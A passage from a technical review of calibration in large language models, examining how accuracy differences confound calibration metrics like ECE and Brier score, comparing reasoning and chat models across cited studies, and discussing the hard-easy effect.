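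Adding answer options can also make a model less accurate but better calibrated. When Kissling and colleagues added wrong options to BEAR questions, accuracy and confidence both fell. For causal models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, so calibration improved. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy at first fell faster, and calibration got worse. Predicting whether calibration will improve therefore requires knowing how both accuracy and confidence change.

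### Stated confidence in 80 models

The same effect appears in models that state their confidence as a number. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. Their results for Qwen3 include both stated confidence and agreement with ten further samples. The average stated confidence column is recomputed as accuracy plus ECE, again assuming overconfidence in every bin.

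| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | Average stated confidence | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.91 | 0.526 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.90 | 0.584 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.90 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.91 | 0.712 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.90 | 0.704 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.93 | 0.689 | 0.817 |

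The smallest model answered a quarter of the questions correctly and the largest answered 70% correctly, but both stated an average confidence of just over 90%. Accuracy rose by 45 points and ECE fell by 43.5 points, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy narrowed entirely because the largest model got more answers right.

Separation also improved with model size. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.71 at 8 billion parameters and then levelled off. The AUROC of agreement between samples rose from 0.63 to 0.82. Both measures are therefore more useful for spotting wrong answers in larger Qwen3 models, even though average stated confidence hardly changes. Part of this gain may come from greater skill alone, as it would for an ideal observer.

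The smallest models' figures are less certain. Tao and colleagues dropped responses that did not follow the required format, which removed up to 5,000 answers from Qwen3-0.6B. Format errors also affected a third measure, in which another language model read each answer and rated how confident it sounded. By this measure, the AUROC was higher for the smallest model (0.763) than for the largest (0.705). Tao and colleagues found that the judge gave low confidence ratings to badly formatted answers, many of which were also wrong, so the format errors inflated the smallest model's AUROC.

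### Equally accurate models can differ widely

If accuracy determined calibration, models with the same accuracy would be about equally well calibrated. Kissling and colleagues tested this by pairing causal models with masked models. In six pairs, accuracy differed by at most 1.3 points, so the uncertainty terms were nearly equal. The causal model had the better Brier score in all six.

| Causal model | Masked model | Accuracy | Brier, margin confidence |
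|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | RoBERTa-base | 15.6% / 16.0% | 0.186 / 0.291 |
| GPT-2 Medium | BERT-base | 18.4% / 18.1% | 0.179 / 0.276 |
| GPT-2 Large | RoBERTa-large | 21.5% / 21.1% | 0.163 / 0.278 |
| OPT-350M | BERT-large | 19.0% / 19.3% | 0.177 / 0.285 |
| Gemma-3-270M | ModernBERT-base | 15.5% / 16.8% | 0.224 / 0.289 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | ModernBERT-large | 21.6% / 22.0% | 0.182 / 0.262 |

The differences range from 0.065 to 0.115, and differences in uncertainty account for less than 0.01 of each. By the earlier calculation, OPT-125M and RoBERTa-base had average base confidences of about 46% and 64%, although both were right about 16% of the time. Kissling and colleagues think the main reason is that a masked model has no well-defined probability for a whole sentence. The probabilities built from its individual tokens are good enough to choose an answer but make poor confidence values.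 Calibration can therefore differ greatly at the same accuracy, but the gap here may come more from how the researchers measured confidence than from how well masked models can judge their answers.

Tao and colleagues' results include pairs of models without this problem. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than Grok-3-beta (79.1% against 77.4%), but its stated confidence was much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.176 against 0.081. GPT-4.1's ECE was 84% of the maximum possible for an overconfident model with its accuracy, while Grok-3-beta's was only 36%. Tao and colleagues give a similar example, a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B that had the lowest accuracy of the leading models they compared, at 67%, but the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC.

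Very accurate models can also hide poor confidence behind a low ECE. In the same study, Phi-4-reasoning had an accuracy of 91.5% and an ECE of 0.075, slightly better than Grok's 0.081. But the largest overconfidence possible at that accuracy is 0.085, so Phi was close to claiming certainty on every question. Its AUROC was 0.578, compared with 0.790 for Grok. (Phi's accuracy may be flattering, since it leaves out answers that the researchers couldn't extract, including those that reasoning models had not finished.)

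### Base models that are calibrated at every size

The built-in correlation disappears if average confidence rises as fast as accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found this in *base* models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They asked each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the most common answer as the model's answer, and the share of samples that gave it as the model's confidence.

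Researchers ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters had small calibration errors, and calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. As accuracy rose from model to model, confidence rose by about the same amount.

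Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how base models learn. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that comes next, using the log score, a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could improve its training score by making that answer a little less likely, and training should find such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Whether it can depends more on the type of question and answer than on the size of the model.

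If this explanation is right, calibration can fail when a model has to reason before answering, because it can't yet predict which answer it will reach. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident. On easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. The explanation doesn't cover training on anything other than a proper score. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between answers.

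Among overconfident models, including many trained to follow instructions, calibration error fell as accuracy rose. However, Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation beyond what the error's upper limit of 1 − a imposes, where a is accuracy. This supports the suspicion that much of the apparent link between capability and calibration follows from arithmetic.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kissling and colleagues, whose OPT and first-generation Gemma models were also base models but were clearly overconfident. The most likely reason is that the two studies measured confidence differently. Kissling and colleagues compared the probabilities of a few ready-made sentences, and their models were sensitive to the wording. Nakkiran and colleagues let the models answer freely and counted the answers. They also note that earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found better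 calibration in larger base models. Whether calibration improves with size therefore depends on which kind of confidence the researchers measure.

### A positive correlation that balancing could produce

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite correlation. The study tested nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics and reasoning problems. Its method uses a model's attention weights to find the parts of its written reasoning that most influenced the answer, then calculates confidence from the probabilities of those parts and the answer. The average correlation between accuracy and ECE was 0.760, so the more accurate models appeared less well calibrated.

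But Li and colleagues calculated ECE on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so every model had an accuracy of 50% in that sample, whatever its accuracy on the full set. Yang and colleagues' weights made a calibrated model look overconfident in the same way, by lowering its accuracy. By the formula given earlier, a calibrated model with accuracy a above 50% would have an ECE of (a − 0.5) × (1 − skill) after balancing. With a skill of 0.2, this is 0.08 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.32 for one that is right 90% of the time. Perfectly calibrated models would therefore also show a positive correlation between accuracy and ECE.

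If a model had the same confidence on every question, its ECE on the balanced set would not depend on its original accuracy, because balancing always sets accuracy to 50%. The positive correlation therefore suggests that the more accurate models were more confident in their right answers, their wrong answers or both. The correlation can't show whether that extra confidence was justified.

Balancing may also explain a result that Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Almost all their methods looked very overconfident on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average probability of the answer tokens, for example, had an ECE of 0.494, close to the 0.5 that a model would get by claiming certainty on every question in a balanced set. Even a calibrated model that was right on 90% of the problems and always reported 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.40 after balancing.

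### Does reasoning improve calibration only through accuracy?

Models of different sizes also differ in many other ways. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, reduced these differences by comparing pairs of models with the same design and size, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason before answering. Their tasks, such as multiplying matrices, require long answers in which a program can check every element. They measured accuracy as the share of elements that were correct.

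Training for reasoning improved accuracy by 78% and ECE by 61%, relative to the instruction-tuned models. In a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable (here, accuracy), higher accuracy explained the improvement in ECE (p < 0.001), and reasoning had no significant effect beyond that (p = 0.567). This is the most direct statistical support for the view that calibration gains come from accuracy.

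The non-significant result from Amit and colleagues is weaker support than it sounds, because it does not show that the remaining effect is zero. Accuracy is also part of the formula for ECE, so the analysis would give the same answer for models whose confidence never changed. Amit and colleagues also adjusted the confidence values before calculating ECE, using whichever correction worked best. Their result is about how well calibrated confidence can become after correction, which may differ from how well calibrated it was originally.

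AUROC, meanwhile, fell by 23% in relative terms. The reasoning models made fewer mistakes, but their confidence separated the remaining mistakes from correct answers less well. In this comparison, the calibration score improved while separation got worse, which is what Kissling and colleagues worried could happen.

Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning models had better ECE and slightly better AUROC on average on MMLU-Pro. The difference may come from how the two studies measured confidence. Tao and colleagues used both the confidence that models expressed in words and their token probabilities. Amit and colleagues relied mostly on the probabilities of tokens in the final answer and left out the reasoning before it. Li and colleagues point out that written reasoning inflates those probabilities, because the reasoning has largely settled the answer by the time a model starts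 to write it. A mistake in the reasoning can then reappear in the final answer with a probability close to 1.

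## Do calibration rankings survive when accuracy is held equal?

Higher accuracy alone can improve a calibration score, so a fair comparison might require both models to be equally accurate. Yang and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, which they call accuracy-controlled evaluation. In 71.7% of their cases, at least one of the three ranked the model with the worse raw ECE as better calibrated. They conclude that raw scores can overstate how well stronger models judge their own answers.

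### Three ways to equalise accuracy

Two of the methods for holding accuracy equal appeared earlier. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and the other reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matches the weaker model's. The new method pools the two models' answers to each question and has both models judge how likely each answer is to be correct.

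The table shows results for one pair of models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, using stated confidence on 1,500 TriviaQA questions. The smaller model answered 41.4% of them correctly and the larger one 71.7%.

| Comparison | ECE, 7B | ECE, 72B | Brier, 7B | Brier, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.312 | 0.205 |
| Same outcome on each question | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.257 | 0.267 |
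| Larger model reweighted | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.387 |
| Same candidate answers | 0.284 | 0.186 | 0.279 | 0.183 |

The larger model has better raw calibration scores than the smaller one. Its scores are slightly worse on questions where both models had the same outcome, and clearly worse after reweighting. They are better again when both models evaluate the same candidates.

The two models had the same outcome on 1,003 of the 1,500 questions. Given their accuracies, this means both were right on about 40% of all questions and both wrong on 27%, so each has an accuracy of 60% on those 1,003. The larger model alone was right on nearly all of the 497 discarded questions, so discarding them lowers its accuracy from 72% to 60% and raises the smaller model's from 41% to 60%. Reweighting leaves the smaller model's results unchanged, but gives each of the larger model's right answers a weight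 of 0.58 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.07.

### How often the rankings changed

Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models. Three pairs differed in size: Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). The other five pairs each compared the same model with more and less reasoning. Three sizes of Qwen3 ran with thinking mode on or off, and the two GPT-OSS models used high or low reasoning effort.

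The questions came from five datasets. FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro test reasoning. There are 120 cases in total across three sources of confidence (stated confidence, P(True) and agreement between ten samples).

Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the gap in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the gap in raw ECE. The more accurate model therefore tended to have the lower ECE, by a wider margin when its lead in accuracy was larger. This correlation is close to the −0.71 that arithmetic alone would produce if all the models were overconfident and the gaps in accuracy and average confidence were independent and had equal variance.

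A comparison *reverses* when the model with the worse raw calibration score has the better score once accuracy is held equal. Over both metrics and all three methods, 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) reversed. About half would have reversed if the controlled results were unrelated to the raw ones. The reversal rate varied with the method, the metric and the source of confidence, and reached 53% (eight of 15) for pairs that differed in size and 65% for pairs that differed in reasoning.

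In 28.3% of the 120 cases, none of the three methods changed the ECE ranking. In another 20.8%, only shared candidates reversed it, and in 20.0%, both reweighting and shared outcomes did. Reversals were less common when the models' accuracies differed by no more than ten percentage points. Above ten points, reversals did not become steadily more common as the gap grew.

Many of these reversals are small enough to be noise. The researchers resampled the questions 2,000 times, and 122 of the 265 reversals held in at least 95% of the resamples. They also applied a stricter test, in which a reversal counts only if the raw and controlled gaps have opposite signs and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Under this test, the share of cases with a reversal under at least one method falls from 71.7% to 25.8% for ECE, and from 70.0% to 37.5% for the Brier score.

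Reversals also occur when answers can earn partial credit. On 500 programming problems graded by the share of tests passed, Qwen2.5-72B's raw ECE was 8.0 points better than the 7B model's. But the 72B model's ECE was 5.9 points worse on problems where both models had the same grade, and 8.5 points worse after reweighting.

### What a reversal proves

If reweighting to equal accuracy reverses the ranking, the raw ranking depended on how many answers each model got right. The reversal does not by itself show that the model ranked lower after reweighting has worse-aligned confidence, because reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. As an earlier section showed, this happens when reweighting lowers the model's accuracy without letting its confidence adjust.

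With confidence measured by agreement between samples on MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-72B had a raw ECE of 0.063, compared with 0.136 for the 7B model. Reweighting the 72B model from 71.6% to 49.0% accuracy raised its ECE to 0.194, which reversed the ranking. But a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy and Brier score would have had an ECE of 0.142 after reweighting, which is also higher than the 7B model's. The same thing happened to the larger Llama model on this dataset. These reversals are not evidence that the larger models are worse calibrated, because perfect calibration would not have prevented them.

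Keeping only the shared outcomes has a similar flaw, since it also selects answers by whether they were right. Yang and colleagues recommend it as a check on reweighting and take agreement between the two as a sign that a conclusion is stable. In 79.2% of cases, the two methods agreed on whether the ranking reversed. But both usually make the more accurate model look more overconfident, so some of that agreement may come from the shared flaw.

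The researchers also suggest comparing the models' confidence on questions both got wrong, where higher confidence from the stronger model might indicate hidden overconfidence. This test, too, would be biased against a calibrated model. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence will be more confident in the shared mistakes than one that is right half the time and always reports 50%, even though both are calibrated.

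The paper's appendix does not answer the objection, because it states but does not test the necessary assumption that confidence in right answers and in wrong answers stays comparable when accuracy shifts. The formal analysis starts from two models with the same confidence in right answers and the same confidence in wrong ones, which the paper presents as an illustration, not a description of real models. Other checks concern precision. For example, the median effective sample size after reweighting is 90% of the original. The resampling measures how much the results depend on the choice of questions, but a calibrated model could still lose in every resample.

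The published tables allow a rough test of the assumption for stated confidence. If Qwen2.5-72B had been as confident in its right and wrong answers on FreshQA as it was on TriviaQA, its FreshQA accuracy of 38.7% would have given it a Brier score of 0.40. Its actual score was 0.45. Of the four other models for which the same calculation is possible, two scored worse than predicted and two scored better.

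A perfectly calibrated model can't have a Brier score above 0.25, but these five models scored between 0.32 and 0.51 on FreshQA. They clearly did not lower their confidence enough when they were less accurate, so reweighting may be close to fair for their stated confidence. FreshQA is an imperfect test because it includes questions with false premises, which may produce unusually confident mistakes.

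Some of the controlled scores in the tables also look wrong. Lowering a model's accuracy can't raise its Brier score by more points than the accuracy drops. Yet for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on FreshQA, reweighting lowers accuracy by 9.3 points and raises the Brier score of its stated confidence by 18.9. This could happen if the Brier score excludes some answers that count toward accuracy.

Another problem is that the comparison of the two GPT-OSS sizes repeats the controlled scores from the reasoning-effort comparisons, even though pairing each model with a different one should have changed the shared questions, weights and candidates. If the reversal counts use the repeated scores, one of the three size comparisons did not equalise accuracy.

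### What judging the same answers measures

The comparison with shared candidates avoids the objection about calibrated models because it doesn't discard or reweight answers based on correctness. Both models assign confidence to the same pool of answers, so the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition is the same for both, as it was for the rain forecasts in Niamey.

However, the comparison does not remove the effect of knowledge. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right, and Model B gets 50 right, all of which A also gets right. When both are wrong, they give different answers. Each model assigns 90% confidence to its own answer and 10% to any other answer.

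The two models follow the same rule, but on the 30 questions that only A got right, A rates both candidates well and B rates both badly. On their own answers, A's Brier score is 0.17 and B's is 0.41. Over the pool, counting a shared answer once, the scores are 0.12 and 0.44, so the gap grows from 0.24 to 0.32 even though the models differ only in how often they are right. This method measures how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones in general, which depends heavily on what it knows. A more accurate model can therefore score better on the shared candidates without being any better at recognising its own mistakes.

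Yang and colleagues say that this comparison can also expose "self-preference bias", where a model favours its own answer even when the other has better support. But a model often chooses an answer because it seems more likely, so higher confidence in that answer isn't necessarily a bias. A test for bias has to keep the answer the same and change only who appears to have given it.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this with six instruction-tuned models. They placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

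| Source of confidence | Rise in average confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

Accuracy can't explain these differences because the options were the same in both conditions. The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed a rise of 11.2 points. The effect also appeared with open-ended questions.

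The experiment tests the effect of apparent ownership, since the researchers put every option in the model's turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. The wording also differed slightly between conditions ("your answer" versus "the answer"). Even so, the results suggest that much of a model's overconfidence can come from the form of the conversation. A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared to be the model's own, and still 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

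When Yang and colleagues asked a model for its stated confidence or P(True) in their accuracy-controlled evaluation, they showed it every answer, including its own, under the label "Proposed Answer". This should weaken any preference for its own answers that depends on the conversation format, although the model might still recognise its own reasoning or style. The raw scores may therefore understate how overconfident the same model would be when asked about an answer it had just given in a chat.

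Even without such a label, a model's confidence in its own answer may reflect more than the chance that the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined the part of stated confidence that token probabilities do not account for. This part was generally a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The same pattern appeared in reasoning models.

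### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Yang and colleagues cite several studies whose comparisons rely on raw scores. Two of them, both from 2025, found that reasoning models are often better calibrated, and another found that longer reasoning harms calibration. Differences in accuracy weaken some of this evidence, but not all of it.

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length. They included factual questions because reasoning does little to raise accuracy on them. On one such set, NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57.0% of questions correctly, against 64.0% for its counterpart GLM-4. GLM-Z1 still had the better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and AUROC (0.721 against 0.643), so higher accuracy cannot explain its better scores.

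The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the third decimal place, so one set is probably a copying error. Without that set, the count is 27 of 30.

An experiment on a single model gives more direct evidence. Yoon and colleagues used another model to delete the alternatives and retraced steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's written reasoning, then asked for an answer and a confidence based on what was left. On TriviaQA, accuracy hardly changed (72.7% before and 73.1% after), but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Considering alternatives therefore seems to improve confidence estimates directly, rather than by raising accuracy.

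Deleting only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" again worsened ECE, to 0.109, but this time AUROC improved, to 0.837. The hedges had kept confidence down without helping the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning models may also achieve better separation because they use finer confidence values. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 61.1% of the reasoning models' stated values were multiples of 5%, compared with 91.4% for other chat models. Their confidence also correlated more strongly with the actual chance of being correct.

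Accuracy explains more of the results in *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B was right 9.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.752. A version trained on long reasoning was right 65.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.240. If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 0.85 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The reasoning model was then slightly more confident, so its lower ECE came entirely from its higher accuracy. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.695, but part of that difference may reflect greater skill at the task.

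Zeng and colleagues separately compared ordinary and reasoning models on only the factual questions that both had attempted. This avoids the flaw in the shared-outcome method because it does not select answers by whether they were right. At 32 billion parameters, the ordinary model and two reasoning models all had accuracies between 17.1% and 17.5%. The ordinary model had the lowest ECE, at 0.591, compared with 0.600 and 0.640 for the reasoning models.

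The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did improve on DeepSeek-V3, with accuracy seven points higher and ECE down from 0.496 to 0.317. By the same calculation as before, its average confidence was about 11 points lower, so the accuracy gain explains less than half of the drop in ECE.

Studies of the same model can report conflicting raw calibration scores, even before any correction for accuracy. On TriviaQA, Yoon and colleagues found that thinking mode improved the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.207 to 0.063, while Yang and colleagues found that it worsened the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.251 to 0.289. Equalising accuracy cannot settle this disagreement.

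The different results may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. Yoon and colleagues told the model to reason about its confidence in the same response as its answer and to choose one of ten labelled ranges, while Yang and colleagues asked for a number in a separate prompt. Yoon and colleagues also used a language model to grade the answers. Yang and colleagues required an exact match with an accepted answer, which may be why thinking mode's accuracy was 64.5% in their study and 76.8% in Yoon's.

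*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) claims that longer reasoning harms calibration. In its experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash read statements from United Nations climate reports and guessed how confident the scientists had been, from "low" to "very high". Its guesses were 6% too high on average with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. But these guesses were the model's answers, not its confidence in them. A model could guess the labels badly and still give confidence scores that match how often it is right. The result therefore concerns a different kind of calibration, and equalising accuracy neither supports nor undermines it.

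Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, made a similar claim about a model's confidence in its own answers, using 47 trick questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then to 0.015 as they allowed more reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every reasoning budget. These results can't both be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

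Comparing the same model's confidence before and after it solves a problem gives better evidence that solving can make confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026), the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. If both confidence values refer to the same answers, accuracy was equal, and solving the problems made confidence both a poorer match for accuracy and worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The paper also reports that in other subjects, confidence was often better calibrated after solving.

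Token probabilities may be especially prone to this kind of harm. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. As their written reasoning progressed, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. An answer also became more probable the more often the reasoning mentioned it.

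## How does confidence respond when questions get harder?

Reweighting a model's answers assumes that its confidence in right and wrong answers would stay the same if its accuracy fell. Researchers can check this by giving models questions of different difficulty and measuring how far confidence drops on the harder ones. To stay calibrated, a model must lower its average confidence by one point for every point of accuracy it loses. Most of the models below lower it by less.

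### Six question sets

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan, Bien and Moore (May 2026) tested 11 models on six question sets. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The gap depends on the mix of questions, and weighting the six sets equally gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. The table averages the 11 models' published results on each set.

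| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. They were slightly less confident about the reading questions than about the logic puzzles, although they got far more of the reading questions right. The comparison is rough, because the sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. HaluEval also differs in that the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them wrong, and told the models that the answers were their own, which can itself raise confidence.

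Eleven models answered the same 86 logic puzzles. Four got at least 95% of them right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Average confidence was 94% in the first group and 78% in the second. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

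Official US life tables give the true probability for each guess. For every age within the margin, the researchers multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of then dying at it, and add up the results:

score = Σ P(reach age i) × P(die at age i, having reached it)

A guess's score is therefore its known probability of being correct, such as 0.35, which removes luck from the measured accuracy. The registered plan had instead scored each guess as right or wrong. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the score of the best possible guess. Questions range from easy, such as guessing within 20 years for a man who is already 80, to very hard, such as guessing within one year for someone young. The best possible guesses would average 56.8% across all questions.

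| Model | Type | Score | Confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
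| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

Accuracy ranges only from 48.4% to 54.5%, with all but one model above 53%, yet ECE ranges from 0.025 to 0.267. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 3, which can't explain a difference of 0.24 in ECE. Confidence alignment therefore differs widely among models with almost the same accuracy, and this comparison involves no reweighting or selection of answers.

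The last column is the slope of a regression of overconfidence on difficulty. It averages 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. When a question becomes ten points harder, overconfidence rises by about 1.7 points in a typical reasoning model and 7.3 points in a typical chat model. If the models' scores fall as fast as the best possible score, confidence drops by 0.83 points for each point of accuracy lost in the reasoning models and by 0.27 in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's slope of 0.996 implies that its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Reweighting would be about right for such a model but badly wrong for DeepSeek-R1.

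Averaged over all 11 models, confidence fell from 80.5% to 34.2% when the margin for guesses narrowed from 20 years to one year, while the true probability fell from 92.0% to 9.6%. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the others.

These results may partly reflect knowledge of life tables. A rough life expectancy is enough for a good guess, but a good probability also depends on how widely ages at death vary, so two models with the same score can differ in how much information they have about the probability. Michael and colleagues had a language model search the written reasoning for signs of recalled table values. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and these two models have the smallest slopes. But recall can't explain the whole advantage of reasoning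 models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence of recall in only one answer, and its slope was 0.177 on the 692 answers with no evidence of it.

LifeEval also makes difficulty easy to see, because the margin is part of the question. On an ordinary exam, a model has to work out how hard a problem is. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, models identified the hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. Red herrings did the most damage on problems the model had rated easy.

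### The hard-easy effect in people

People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported it in 1977 for general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People were overconfident on question sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

Random error in reported confidence can make people look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, even if they don't misjudge what they know. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) developed this account in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Its internal estimate is always correct, but a quarter of the time it reports 50% instead of 90%, or the reverse. Its average confidence is then 80%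 on the easy questions, which looks ten points underconfident, and 60% on the hard ones, which looks ten points overconfident.

Sorting the same answers by confidence gives the opposite impression. Answers reported at 90% are right 80% of the time, and answers reported at 50% are right 60% of the time, so the model now looks overconfident when it is sure and underconfident when it is unsure. Erev and colleagues used this reversal to reconcile two lines of research that seemed to conflict. Studies that compared judgments with known probabilities found underconfidence, while studies that measured accuracy at each confidence level found overconfidence.

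This kind of noise leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy, at 70% in the example. It therefore can't fully explain the results for LifeEval's chat models, whose confidence averaged 14 points above their scores.

### Better models with the same weak response

If confidence changes little as questions get harder, a more accurate model can also look better calibrated. Suppose two models are both 80% confident when they are right 80% of the time, and their confidence moves by 0.3 percentage points for each percentage-point change in accuracy. Each model answers an easy set and a hard set of equal size.

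| Model and question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, easy | 70% | 77% | +7 |
| Weaker model, hard | 40% | 68% | +28 |
| Stronger model, easy | 90% | 83% | −7 |
| Stronger model, hard | 60% | 74% | +14 |

The weaker model is overconfident by 17.5 points on average and has an ECE of 0.175, while the stronger model is overconfident by 3.5 points and has an ECE of 0.105. But when harder questions lower accuracy by 30 points, both models' confidence drops by only nine. An even harder set of questions would make the stronger model as overconfident as the weaker one is now.

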